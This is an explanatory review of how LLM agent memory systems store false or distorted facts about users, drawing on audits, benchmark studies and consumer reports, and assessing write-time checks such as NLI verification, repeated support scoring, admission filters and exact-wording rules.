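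Li and colleagues also built a remedy that groups entries by their common origin and gives each group at most one place in the prompt. It excludes old entries that a correction has replaced and directs the model to the verified fact. The full remedy raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0%, averaged over histories with and without copies. Grouping and exclusion alone lowered accuracy to 63.7%, so the gain depended on supplying the right answer. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the full remedy reduced accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. The benchmark also supplied labels for each entry's origin, which many real stores lack.

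### An audit of 10,134 entries

*mem0-vigil-recall* (jamebobob, 2026) reports an audit of the memories that a personal agent stored over 32 days of real use, from 23 February to 26 March 2026. The agent used a modified version of Mem0. The extractor was gemma2:2b, a small open model from Google, for the first 20 days and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the last 12. The operator reviewed all 10,134 entries and judged 97.8% of them to be junk. That leaves about 223 useful entries, or seven a day out of more than 300 saved. The operator archived the project in April.

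The figure counts junk entries, so it is not a hallucination rate. The operator gave the categories and the comparison of the two models in a discussion thread on Mem0's code repository, issue 4573. A summary on Socket, a site that lists software packages, describes the junk as "duplicates, trivia, one-off chatter, dead states", all of which can be accurate records of the conversation. The summary comes from the developer of a memory filter, who has an interest in the problem looking large, and it doesn't include the number of fabricated entries.

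Re-extraction would produce duplicates, but duplicates can also fill a store because the user or the agent's instructions repeat the same thing every day. Even harmless junk takes up places in search results.

The small model is unlikely to explain all the junk. If entries arrived at a steady rate, Claude wrote about 3,800 of them. Even if all 223 useful entries were Claude's, 94% of its output would have been junk. But the rate may have changed when the model did, and the operator had modified the software. The audit is one person's judgement of one agent, and the operator says other people disputed parts of it in the thread. It covers a period before Mem0's redesign in April.

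### Repeated rewriting

Some systems revise their entries as new experience arrives, so an error in one version becomes part of the input for the next. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), using lessons that agents write for themselves about how to solve tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 19 visual puzzles without any memory. The researchers then supplied the correct solutions one at a time and had a model revise the lessons after each. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen to about 53%. (The abstract gives a failure rate of 54%, which the detailed results contradict.) When a model wrote the lessons from all the solutions in one pass, accuracy stayed at 100%.

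Both methods used the same correct solutions, so the repeated rewriting caused the loss. The researchers found that models merged lessons from unrelated problems, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and generalised from too few cases. Dropping a condition is the same error as recording Nadia's possible cookery course as definite, but each rewrite gives the model another chance to make that error.

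Stronger models' scores also rose and then fell when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so its memory still helped. Facts about a person may degrade less than these lessons because they are shorter and require less generalisation.

Updates can damage such facts too. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that a version of Mem0 that still updated entries sometimes changed an entry's date but not its content. The paper also found that deletions made up only 1.02% of this version's additions, updates and deletions, so it removed few entries of any kind.

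### When several agents share a store

There is little evidence on shared memory stores. Li and colleagues cite MANBENCH, a benchmark for collective false memories in groups of agents, but their own experiment tests one agent at a time.

Sharing a memory store between agents could make the loop harder to detect. Suppose a travel agent and a shopping agent both use Nadia's store. The travel agent retrieves the false entry, requests a gluten-free meal for her flight, and records the request. The shopping agent finds both entries and adds gluten-free bread to her usual order, which creates a third entry. Because the entries now come from different agents, they seem independent unless there is a record of their common origin. The shopping agent may also have no access to the conversation about soup.

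Mixing several people's memories can put facts about the wrong person into prompts, even when every entry is accurate. In the experiment that put ten conversations into one store, this happened in more than half of the prompts about speakers who shared a name. The modified Mem0 in the audit kept a separate memory for each agent, which would stop an error from spreading between agents. The error could still multiply within one agent's memory.

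### Reports from consumer products

Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Andrew Grush, a journalist at Android Authority, ran a fictional stock-market simulation with ChatGPT to see how it would respond. Six months later, ChatGPT was still citing the simulation as real in conversations that had nothing to do with shares. The detail that the simulation was fictional had apparently been lost. This could have happened when ChatGPT saved a memory or when it drew on an old conversation, but Clubic's article doesn't establish which.

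True memories can also lead to false conclusions. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times reports that Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer, mentioned his divorce to a chatbot so that it would leave his wife out of a trip. The chatbot then attributed his busy schedule and a frustrating day at work to the divorce, a connection it had supplied itself. If an extractor later read one of those replies, it could store "Brian is stressed at work because of his divorce", turning the chatbot's passing guess into a stored composition error.

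People who share an account can also share a memory store. The same article describes a chatbot that helps one person polish a résumé, then offers career advice to someone else on the account. This is an illustration, like the article's example of the child with ADHD.

In a hypothetical from Google, Gemini mistakes a parent for a golfer, and he corrects it by saying that he dislikes golf. Users can only make such a correction if they notice the mistake. The article gives the example of a chatbot that steers someone worried about money towards higher-paying jobs without revealing which memory it used. Joshua Joseph, a scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says in the article that memory definitely affects results and that "we don't really know how much".

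In the same article, Google says users can block specific information from coming up again, Microsoft says users can edit or delete memories, and OpenAI says it has improved how memory finds details. Anthropic declined to comment. Perhaps few users use these controls. In a poll of Android Authority's readers, who probably know more about these settings than most people do, 54% saw no need to clean up their assistant's memory, while 24% had done so and noticed an improvement.

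Clubic reports that when ChatGPT's memory is full, the system automatically removes the oldest and least consulted information first. A false entry about diet or work that comes up every week could therefore be among the last removed.

### Which stage causes wrong answers

A wrong answer can have causes other than a false entry. To find them, Jiang and colleagues examined 467 wrong answers, out of 1,711 questions, that arose without any planted errors. They replaced one stage's output at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer became right. This located the source of 394 of the wrong answers.

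*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) used a similar method but measured lost accuracy instead of counting failures. It first gave the answering model the exact stored items that contained the answer, which removes the effect of retrieval. It then gave the model the original evidence, which also removes the effect of writing to memory. The table shows each stage's share of the lost accuracy, with some figures calculated from the published totals.

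| Study and type of memory | Writing | Updating | Retrieval | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, records of text and images | 18% | 10% | 34% | 38% |
| *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, notes written by a model | 80% | Not separated | 6% | 14% |
| *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, passages retrieved by search (RAG) | 1% | Not separated | 81% | 18% |

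In the second study, the two types of memory each lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy at the answering stage. The notes lost another 47 points at the writing stage and 4 at retrieval, while the passages lost almost nothing at the writing stage and 36 points at retrieval. A figure for the share of errors caused by extraction therefore describes a particular memory design more than agents in general.

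None of these shares measures how often extraction hallucination occurs. Writing failures include facts that the system left out, and Jiang and colleagues' definition may exclude some invented entries. Under that definition, a stage is at fault if it receives a needed fact and doesn't pass it on. Inventing an entry about something the user never discussed doesn't lose a needed fact, so an answer based on that entry would probably count as an answering error.

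*Ground Truth First* (2026) compared memory systems' entries about 11 scripted users with the facts in their scripts. When a system had distorted or omitted the relevant fact, it answered 24.2% of questions wrongly, compared with 1.6% when the fact was recorded accurately. Of all wrong answers, 79% involved a distorted or missing fact. The link may not be causal, since facts that are hard to record may also be hard to answer questions about. The same model judged the entries and the answers, and nobody has yet compared its audits with human ones.

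Deng and colleagues instead had annotators from their own team trace 160 failures in four systems. The annotators traced each failure to the earliest operation whose correction would have made the answer correct, assuming every later step worked perfectly. Failures began during extraction or updating more often in Mem0 than in EverMemOS, another memory product, which had very few extraction errors. The extraction problem they describe in Mem0 is mainly lost fine detail. Because their method counts only the earliest decisive error, even when a later one would also have spoiled the answer, it tends to increase the share of failures attributed to writing memories.

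Automated tracing is not yet a good substitute for this work. With GPT-5.4, their two tracing methods named the right type of error in about 54% of cases and the exact faulty operation in 38% and 46%. The results were still useful for repairs. When an automatic optimiser rewrote only the prompts that tracing had identified as sources of error, Mem0's score on the LOCOMO benchmark rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. Without tracing, the optimiser reduced the score to 44.73%.

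Errors accumulate, so a single cause can be hard to isolate. *EdgeMem* (2026), which promotes a memory system that uses no language model to write entries, traced 27 failures in rival systems. It found that one failure often involved several faults, because a detail altered at one stage is "consumed as ground truth by the next".

Some studies can't detect false entries because of how they select or classify failures. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) divides 722 of Mem0's failures into retrieval, comprehension and application failures, and finds that comprehension failures are the most common. It includes only cases in which the system passed a test of knowing the user's preference but failed to act on it, which rules out the writing stage as a cause. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses "hallucination" only for answers that contradict the retrieved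 memories. If an agent retrieved the false entry about Nadia's diet and repeated it faithfully, this scheme would probably record a "utilization failure", attributing the error to the model that read the entry instead of the one that wrote it.

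## Can false entries be caught before they are saved?

The best time to stop a false entry is before the system saves it, while the conversation is still available and no other entry has copied the error. Developers try to do this by restricting what the extractor may write, or by adding a write-time check that compares each proposed entry with its source. The restrictions come mostly from practical experience, and there are hardly any published tests of them. Researchers have tested the checks, but mostly on errors they planted.

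### Restrictions on the extractor

One common rule lets the extractor take facts only from the user's messages. MemoryPlugin's *The Field Guide to AI Memory* quotes a line from a Mem0 prompt: "YOU WILL BE PENALIZED IF YOU INCLUDE INFORMATION FROM ASSISTANT OR SYSTEM MESSAGES." In the *HaluMem* data, an extractor that obeyed this line would not have stored Mark as a supportive friend, because only the assistant named him. The rule wouldn't help the woman who asked about her father's penicillin allergy, since she wrote that message herself.

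The rule can also lose correct facts. If the assistant asks whether a user is vegetarian and the user replies "Yes", only the assistant's message states the fact. Yang and colleagues' results for ProMem, whose first prompt directs the model to the user's messages, suggest how large the loss may be. On LongMemEval questions about what the assistant had said, ProMem answered 42.67% correctly, while a system that retrieved passages of the original conversation answered 98.21%. The two systems differ in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. ProMem scored higher overall, at 72.12% against 65.09%.

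*NeuSymMS* combines its fixed fields with other restrictions, such as a limit of ten facts per turn. The developers also set the model's temperature to 0.1, which makes its word choice less random and its output more repeatable. However, a model that tends to infer a home from a workplace will do so more consistently at a low temperature. The fixed fields did not prevent that inference in the developers' Mountain View example.

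The prompt also requires explicit relations for things that have ended, such as "no_longer_has" or "stopped". This should keep an extractor from turning "I stopped eating meat" into a record that the user eats meat. In the developers' example, the store lists a cat named Whiskers and the user says, "My cat died." The extractor returns the relation "died" with the value "cat named Whiskers", and fixed rules retract the entry for the pet.

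The example works only because the extractor supplies a name that isn't in the message. For contradictions, the rules treat two values as the same if their spelling is at least 85% similar, and "cat" is only about 17% similar to "cat named Whiskers". If the rules apply that threshold here too, an extractor that wrote just "cat" would leave Whiskers in the store. The developers haven't measured any of these restrictions. Their planned evaluation covers task success, retrieval, consistency and cost, but they don't mention counting false entries.

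When a model proposes to merge or delete entries, it sometimes returns an identifier it never received. Mem0 therefore shows the model short labels such as "0", "1" and "2", which ordinary code converts back to the real identifiers. MemoryPlugin recommends this too, and advises developers to check that every returned identifier was on the list the model received and that the user owns the entry, but it gives no error rates. These measures prevent changes to entries that don't exist or that belong to someone else, but a model can still pick the wrong label or attach a false sentence to a valid one.

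### Testing each entry against its closest message

ProMem adds a separate check for omissions after extraction. GPT-4o-mini drafts entries from the whole session, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, lists the session's events. An embedding model compares the two lists, and any event without a close match in the draft becomes an extra entry. These extra entries could also be false.

The next stage tests the entries by natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model receives a premise and a hypothesis and assigns one of three labels:

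- **Entailment** means that the hypothesis follows from the premise.
- **Contradiction** means that the premise rules the hypothesis out.
- **Neutral** means that the premise does neither.

Suppose the premise is Nadia's message "I might take a cookery course in the autumn." It entails "Nadia is considering a cookery course" and contradicts "Nadia has ruled out a cookery course." The sentence "Nadia is taking a cookery course" is neutral, because "might" leaves the matter open.

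ProMem matches each entry to the most relevant turn of the conversation, and the NLI model checks whether that turn entails the entry. If it does, the system keeps the entry. Otherwise, a language model splits the entry into facts that each contain one piece of information, and the NLI model tests each fact against the same turn. If a fact fails, a language model either corrects it to match the turn or discards it. The system then reassembles the remaining facts.

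If the extractor had written "Nadia is taking a cookery course at Northside in the autumn", the check should label it neutral and split it into three facts, so that the system can remove the false part without losing the rest. The language model should correct "Nadia is taking a cookery course" to "Nadia might take a cookery course", keep the autumn date, and discard the claim about Northside, which does not appear in her message.

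Checking an entry against a single turn could also remove correct details. If a user writes "I'm moving to Berlin" and two messages later adds "in March", the two messages together support the entry "The user is moving to Berlin in March", but neither supports all of it alone. The language model that makes the final decision is given only one of those messages, so it could discard the month.

Yang and colleagues measured what each stage contributes by removing the stages one at a time and repeating the test on HaluMem. All figures are percentages.

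| Version | Completeness | Accuracy | Hallucinated answers | Answers with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ProMem | 81.37 | 94.68 | 17.43 | 19.14 |
| Without the NLI check | 80.84 | 93.43 | 21.40 | 18.25 |
| Without the completeness check | 69.48 | 94.51 | 18.00 | 23.55 |
| One extraction with no checks | 54.03 | 92.64 | 25.13 | 24.27 |

The NLI check raised accuracy by 1.25 percentage points and reduced hallucinated answers by about 4 points. Completeness did not fall, so the system can't have lost many annotated facts by relying on one turn. But the accuracy gain is small, and Yang and colleagues give no margin of error for it. The accuracy score also appears to be HaluMem's target precision, so it would not reflect the removal of any false entries about unannotated subjects.

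A separate count shows the same pattern, with the check flagging 108 of 1,284 entries (8.4%) extracted by GPT-4o-mini and 348 of 2,199 (15.8%) extracted by Llama 3.1 8B. These counts include any false alarms and exclude any errors the check missed.

The results were less encouraging when Llama 3.1 8B handled both extraction and answering. ProMem captured more facts than Mem0, but its accuracy was slightly lower (82.32% versus 82.56%). In the main setup, ProMem needs an average of 4.26 language model calls and 21 seconds per session, but it can run in the background so the user doesn't have to wait.

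### Scoring support several times

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, replace the three NLI labels with a score. Their system gives a language model the source text $c$ and a candidate entry $m$ and asks for a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the text contradicts the candidate or gives it no support, 0.5 means partial or ambiguous support, and 1 means full and direct support. The prompt tells the model not to use outside knowledge. The system repeats the request $K$ times and averages the scores:

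$$\hat{p}(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

The system saves the candidate if the average is at or above a threshold $\tau$. Zhang and Li recommend $K = 5$ and $\tau = 0.7$. Suppose the model scores "Nadia is taking a cookery course in the autumn" at 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The average is 0.6, so the system rejects the entry. If both scores of 0.5 had been 0.75, the average would have been 0.7 and the system would have saved the entry.

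Repeating the question helped little. On the synthetic test data, with Qwen2.5-32B, false entries made up 6.89% of the saved entries with one score and 5.57% with ten. Raising the threshold helped more. With five scores, the false share fell from 6.89% at a threshold of 0.3 to 1.19% at 0.7. Zhang and Li print ten sample decisions from real conversations, and the average is exactly 0 or 1 in all of them, so the five scores must have agreed each time. Four of the ten decisions were wrong, and averaging could not correct them because the model had made the same error in all five scores.

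A faster version needs only one pass through the model. The prompt asks whether the source directly supports the candidate, and the system reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

$$\hat{p}_{\log}(m \mid c) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" a probability of 0.06, the score is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. Calculating the score this way takes 23–28 milliseconds per entry, compared with 264–363 for five scores, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. The method worked at least as well as using five scores on short, clear texts, where the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. On long real conversations, it allowed more false entries to be saved with all four models that Zhang and Li tested. With Qwen, the share of false entries was 40.0% instead of 34.1%.

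For developers who can't tune a threshold, Zhang and Li offer one that rises from 0.4 when the store is empty to 0.8 when it is full. On the synthetic data with Qwen, it left a false-entry rate of 5.93%, about five times the rate with the fixed threshold. It is also lowest at the start, so the errors it lets through then have the most time to spread.

### How well the scoring worked

Zhang and Li built three sets of test data, each with equal numbers of true and false statements, so if a system saved everything, half of its entries would be false. LoCoMo-Contam uses ten long conversations from the LOCOMO benchmark, and MSC-Contam uses 20 shorter ones between speakers with assigned personas. MemContam uses five short invented texts, including a recipe and a spacecraft's mission log. Each table cell gives the share of saved entries that were false, followed by the share of correct facts the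 system kept.

| Model doing the checking | LoCoMo-Contam | MSC-Contam | MemContam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.1% / 58% | 36.7% / 93% | 1.2% / 100% |
| Gemma4-31B | 18.9% / 60% | 26.9% / 93% | 3.4% / 100% |
| Llama4-Scout | 29.7% / 52% | 40.0% / 95% | 14.0% / 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% / 68% | 32.1% / 93% | 0.2% / 100% |

The Gemma and Llama4-Scout rows use the rising threshold, so the differences between models are partly due to the threshold. With the fixed threshold, Llama4-Scout's false share on MemContam was only 0.3%.

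The percentages for Qwen are based on small numbers of statements. On MSC-Contam, the published rates imply that the system saved 38 of 41 true statements, but also 22 of 41 false ones, which is more than half. On LoCoMo-Contam, they imply that it caught 35 of 50 false statements (70%) but also rejected 21 of 50 true ones (42%). Zhang and Li say these rejections happen mainly when a conversation states a fact indirectly or spreads it over many turns.

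An even split between true and false makes the check look more worthwhile than it might be in practice. If a share $f$ of an extractor's candidates is false, and the check accepts a share $a$ of the false ones and $r$ of the true ones, the false share after checking is

$$f' = \frac{fa}{fa + (1-f)r}$$

Suppose 20 of every 100 candidates are false, close to the rate in Liu and Zhao's audit. With Qwen's rates on LoCoMo-Contam ($a = 0.30$, $r = 0.58$), the system would block 14 false entries and lose about 34 true ones, and the false share would fall from 20% to about 11%. With Qwen's rates on MSC-Contam, the system would block about 9 false entries and lose only 6 true ones, and the false share would fall to about 13%. The second result is much better for an agent that needs to remember its user, even though it leaves about 5 more false entries in the store.

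The two tests on real conversations give little evidence of whether users would get better answers, because Zhang and Li placed the correct facts in memory before testing the check. The answering model could find those facts regardless of the check's results, so answer scores hardly changed. On ordinary LOCOMO conversations without planted errors, the score fell slightly, from 0.271 to 0.267. Zhang and Li conclude that their method suits entries drawn from documents and software tools better than memory built up over many turns of conversation.

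### How planted errors differ from real ones

The synthetic result of 1.2% is much better than the others, and Zhang and Li call it an upper bound on performance. The source texts are short and unambiguous, and the same Qwen model generated and checked the test statements. Some false statements were also easy to spot. One method of making them replaced a name such as "MIT" with "Another". A fallback method added "which is incorrect" to the end of a true statement, a label that an extractor's own errors would not have.

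The false statements in the two conversation tests are more natural. A language model changed one detail, turning "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" into "Caroline moved from Germany 4 years ago." It then rewrote the statement as a message from one of the speakers. The extractor turned this message into an entry, which the system compared with its existing memories, including the fact about Sweden.

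In this test, the message itself contains the false detail, so an extractor that records Germany has copied the message faithfully. The test therefore measures whether the check detects a conflict with an earlier memory, not whether it can catch a detail that the extractor invented. Such a check could also reject true updates. If Nadia told the agent she had moved from York to Leeds, her new address would conflict with the stored one just as Germany conflicts with Sweden.

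The correct version was also always in memory, and the instructions for creating false statements required each one to contradict it directly. Extractors often make errors that contradict nothing. If an extractor records that Nadia is learning to cook for her sister's sake, nothing in the conversation says otherwise, and an invented job title is usually about something the user never mentioned. The checker then has to notice that support is missing, which is harder than finding two statements that disagree. These errors also come from the extractor's tendencies, which the checker may share.

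The labels also add some uncertainty. One message had a false date for a dance class, but the extractor left out the date and wrote "Jon and Gina attended a dance class together." The system saved this entry, and Zhang and Li counted it as false even though it didn't include the false date. Another message changed one of Melanie's hobbies to pottery. Memory already listed pottery among her hobbies, so it was reasonable for the check to accept the entry.

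### Why usefulness scores miss false entries

Some systems filter proposed entries by asking whether they are worth keeping. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, describe A-MAC, a filter that researchers at the software company Workday developed. It calculates a weighted sum of five scores between 0 and 1:

$$S(m) = w_1U(m) + w_2C(m) + w_3N(m) + w_4R(m) + w_5T(m)$$

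$U$ is a language model's estimate of future usefulness. $N$ is novelty, which is high when the entry differs from those already stored. $R$ is recency, which halves about every 69 hours. $T$ depends on the type of information and is higher for lasting facts, such as preferences, than for passing moods. $C$, called confidence, measures how closely the entry's wording matches the conversation. The system learns the weights from examples and accepts an entry if the total reaches a threshold, which was 0.55 in the best version.

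Suppose Nadia writes, "I have a job interview in Leeds on Friday." A correct entry lists the interview on Friday, and a false one lists it on Thursday. The two entries are equally useful, equally recent and of the same type, and they differ from the stored memories by almost the same amount, so four of the five scores can't separate them. Zhang and Li make this argument with a graduation date changed from 2012 to 2015.

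They leave out the confidence score, which is meant to catch unsupported details but changes little when one word is different. The score uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. "Nadia has a job interview in Leeds on Friday" shares seven words in order with her nine-word message, so it scores 7/9, or 0.78. Changing Friday to Thursday reduces the shared words to six and the score to 0.67. If all five scores had equal weight, the false day would lower the total by about 0.02.

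An accurate paraphrase can score lower than a false entry that copies almost all of the message, because the score rises with the amount of copied wording. For example, "Nadia will be interviewed for a post in Leeds this Friday" shares only four words in order with the message and scores 0.40.

Removing the confidence score lowered A-MAC's F1 score only from 0.583 to 0.568, while removing the type score lowered it to 0.476. The test labels seem to reflect whether a memory was worth keeping, so these results don't show how well confidence detects false entries, and A-MAC's precision of 41.7% doesn't mean that most of its saved entries were false. The filter could still remove trivial entries before the system checks whether the rest are supported, which takes more compute.

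### Requiring the source's own words

A stricter rule can make word matching sensitive to small changes. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTxn*, describe a system in which every proposed fact has to cite a passage from its source. The system first confirms that the passage really appears there. It then accepts the value $v$ only if all its words appear in the cited passage $e$ in the same order:

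$$T(v) \preceq T(e)$$

$T$ turns a text into a list of its content words, and $\preceq$ means that leaving words out of the second list can give the first. If the source mentions a 30-day return policy, the value "30-day" passes and "14-day" fails. The test needs no language model, so it is fast and always gives the same result for the same input.

Cui and colleagues tested the rule on 60 supported facts and 179 altered versions from 12 test items. They made the false versions by inserting a negation, rearranging the words or substituting a word that was not in the source. The rule accepted all 60 supported facts and rejected all 179 false ones. A Qwen model doing the same job wrongly accepted 72 (40%) of the false versions and wrongly rejected three supported facts. A simpler rule, which required 95% of the words to appear in any order, accepted 64 false versions.

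The perfect score is unsurprising, because every false version broke the rule by design. An inserted "not" or a substituted word does not appear in the cited passage, and rearranged words are in the wrong order. The comparison with Qwen is more informative, because it shows that a language model can miss even simple alterations.

The rule misses many errors that leave words out. The value "take a cookery course" passes because all its words appear in order in Nadia's message about the autumn, even though the value omits "might". The rule also tests only the value, not the relation. In the NeuSymMS example, the false home address would pass because "Mountain View" appears in the user's message about a new job.

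The rule can also reject good entries. If a user writes that they moved "in March", an entry dated "March 2026" fails unless the cited passage contains the year. Cui and colleagues say their rule does not establish whether a statement is true or whether its words keep the roles they had in the source. They did not test it on naturally occurring updates.

When two accepted facts conflict, MemTxn shows the answering model the most recent one. In one test item, an earlier memory gives Cédric Klapisch's citizenship as France and a later one gives Malaysia. MemTxn answers "Malaysia". The benchmark counts this as correct because it treats the latest statement as true. Likewise, a newer false entry saying that Nadia lives in Leeds would hide the correct one about York.

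The system keeps old versions and can restore the whole store to an earlier state, which it did without failure in tests on deliberately damaged databases. But recovery starts only when an outside detector reports a fault, and the detector would probably miss a false address in the correct format.

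## Why do checks against the conversation still fail?

Liu and Zhao tested write-time checks on entries that language models had written while building a memory, rather than on planted errors. Three models checked these entries against the conversation and let most of the unsupported ones through. In one case, 19% of the stored entries were unsupported with the check, compared with 20% without it.

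### An audit of 400 unedited entries

Half the entries come from LOCOMO conversations and half from HaluMem-Medium. Each cites the passages that supposedly support it. Liu and Zhao had every entry judged twice, once with only the cited passages and once with up to 12 more from earlier in the history. They found the extra passages with BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. They left out later messages and didn't reveal which passages the entry had cited.

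The citations alone were insufficient for 42.5% of LOCOMO entries and 51.0% of HaluMem entries. The wider history supported about 60% of these, which raised the share of supported entries from 53.5% to 79.5% for LOCOMO and from 47.0% to 77.0% for HaluMem. This left 17–21% of entries unsupported. A system that deleted every entry with inadequate citations would therefore lose many correct memories.

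More context can also expose an error. One entry reads, "Tim has been learning to play the violin for about four months". The history mentions learning the violin in one exchange and about four months of playing the piano in another. The entry passed a check against its cited passages but failed one against the wider history.

The errors in the other published examples are just as easy to overlook. A speaker who is learning about car body modifications is recorded as having made them. Sam is frustrated with his new phone, but is recorded as frustrated with his drawing. Calvin has a deal to continue working with Frank Ocean, but the entry describes the collaboration as new.

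### Composition errors in formal terms

Liu and Zhao's rule, which requires support for every claim, relation and qualification in an entry, can be written as a formula. If $\mathcal{O}(m)$ is the set of these obligations for an entry $m$, and $E$ is the evidence, the entry's label is

$$Y(m, E) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } E \text{ supports every } o \in \mathcal{O}(m) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

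The earlier example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", therefore scores 0 if the conversation establishes everything except the reason. A composition error of this kind joins two facts $a$ and $b$ by a relation $r$ such that

$$E \models a, \qquad E \models b, \qquad E \not\models r(a, b)$$

where $\models$ means "establishes". The conversation only has to leave the relation open.

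Real errors seem to take this form much more often than they contradict the conversation. In a set of 160 entries for which the paper gives a full count, only 4 of 631 obligations were finally labeled "contradicted". Zhang and Li's check caught most of the errors planted in LOCOMO conversations, but those errors contradicted facts already in memory.

Two shortcuts make the test impossible to apply correctly. The first is to compare an entry with one passage at a time and keep the best score, which rejects a valid entry whenever no single passage is enough to support it. Of the 201 entries that their own citations supported, 39 needed more than one passage. ProMem has this weakness because it compares an entry with the closest turn. The second shortcut is to split an entry into facts and discard the connection between them. "The user moved because of the job" and "The user moved and has a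 new job" then produce the same list, so a checker that receives only the list can't tell them apart.

### What the checkers let through

The admission test used the 391 entries with settled labels, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not. The checkers were Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B, all open models of moderate size. Each checked the entries in three ways, using only the cited passages, the wider history, or the wider history with the entry's obligations listed in the prompt. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

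| Checker | What it received | Unsupported entries admitted | Supported entries kept | Unsupported share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% | 19.9% |
| Qwen | Citations | 84.6% | 90.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen | Wider history and obligations | 76.9% | 90.7% | 17.4% |
| Gemma | Citations | 66.7% | 83.7% | 16.6% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% | 16.5% |
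| Gemma | Wider history and obligations | 59.0% | 93.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama | Citations | 83.3% | 94.6% | 18.0% |
| Llama | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama | Wider history and obligations | 88.5% | 97.4% | 18.4% |

With citations alone, Qwen kept 283 of the 313 supported entries and 66 of the 78 unsupported ones:

$$\frac{66}{283 + 66} \approx 18.9\%$$

Qwen rejected 42 entries, of which 30 were valid and 12 were unsupported. Rejecting 42 entries at random would have removed about 8 unsupported ones.

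Qwen admitted 60 of the 78 unsupported entries with the most detailed check, down from 66 with the simpler one. The two checks disagreed on 18 entries, and the detailed one was right on 12 of them. If neither check were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time, so the test doesn't establish that the added detail helped Qwen.

Gemma did best with the obligations listed, but it still accepted more than half of the unsupported entries. Llama accepted more unsupported entries with this check than with citations alone. The wider history helped both models keep valid entries but also led them to accept more unsupported ones.

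Qwen's results on the valid entries are weaker than they look. By calculation from the published rates, 112 of the 313 needed evidence beyond the passages they cited. Qwen accepted 92 of those (82%) when it was given only the cited passages. That is close to its 85% acceptance rate for unsupported entries, whereas it accepted 95% of the entries whose citations did support them. It seems to have responded mostly to whether an entry fitted the passages, and much less to whether they proved it.

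These figures also depend on how strict each checker was. Liu and Zhao set Qwen's threshold using other conversations, apparently aiming to reject no more than 10% of valid entries. A higher threshold would block more false entries but also more true ones. At its default setting, Qwen admitted 96–99% of the unsupported entries. Gemma and Llama gave nearly all-or-nothing scores, so their thresholds couldn't be usefully tuned. The table is therefore more reliable for comparing methods within one model than for ranking the models.

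### The distributed-evidence paradox

To find out why checkers accept so many false entries, Liu and Zhao built 70 matched families of four examples each. Within a family, the evidence is either close together or spread across the history, and the entry is either valid or invalid. The examples share distracting passages and are padded to equal length with text from the same conversation. In an invalid example, the facts are all there but nothing supports the relation between them.

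When the facts were spread out, Qwen caught only 6 of the 70 invalid entries if asked about each entry as a whole, and 8 if given its obligations. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox. A good checker has to combine facts from different sessions because many valid entries depend on that, but several related facts also make a false connection between them more convincing.

Suppose an agent claims that Nadia is considering a cookery course because of her sister's illness. A checker would find both the course and the illness in the conversation, and could accept the claim even though Nadia never gave that reason.

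A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers kept the same false entries but replaced the related facts with irrelevant conversation of the same length, in the same positions. Qwen had accepted 88% of the false entries when the related facts were present. After the replacement, it accepted 10% when it judged whole entries and none when it had the obligations. The length and distance of the evidence can't explain the difference, since they were the same in both versions.

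Qwen could also use distant evidence when it clearly settled the question. When the researchers removed every passage that supported a valid entry's relation, Qwen switched to rejecting the entry in 88–100% of cases, depending on the method. It almost always rejected an entry when a later passage corrected it. It did poorly when the history contained the two facts but nothing about the link between them.

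A keyword search for "Nadia", "cookery" and "coeliac" returns the passages that make the false link look credible. This may be why the wider history led Gemma and Llama to accept more unsupported entries.

### Checking an entry in parts

Liu and Zhao also compared several ways of presenting an entry to the checker, using 512 constructed examples. Each cell gives the share of unsupported relations that the model detected, then the share it kept of valid entries that needed more than one passage.

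| Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole entry | 60.8% / 84.6% | 93.7% / 92.3% |
| Check simple claims separately | 16.5% / 74.4% | 0% / 100% |
| Ask questions about who did what | 39.2% / 56.4% | 97.5% / 20.5% |
| Check each obligation separately | 29.1% / 89.7% | 98.7% / 76.9% |

Splitting an entry into simple claims was the worst method at detecting errors because it tends to drop the relation between the claims. Checking each obligation should have fixed this, and it helped Gemma detect errors, but Gemma also rejected nearly a quarter of the valid entries. Another method listed the claims and their links in short lines. For Qwen, it was the best compromise between detecting errors (59.5%) and accepting valid entries (94.9%), but with Gemma it rejected all 39 valid entries that needed several passages.

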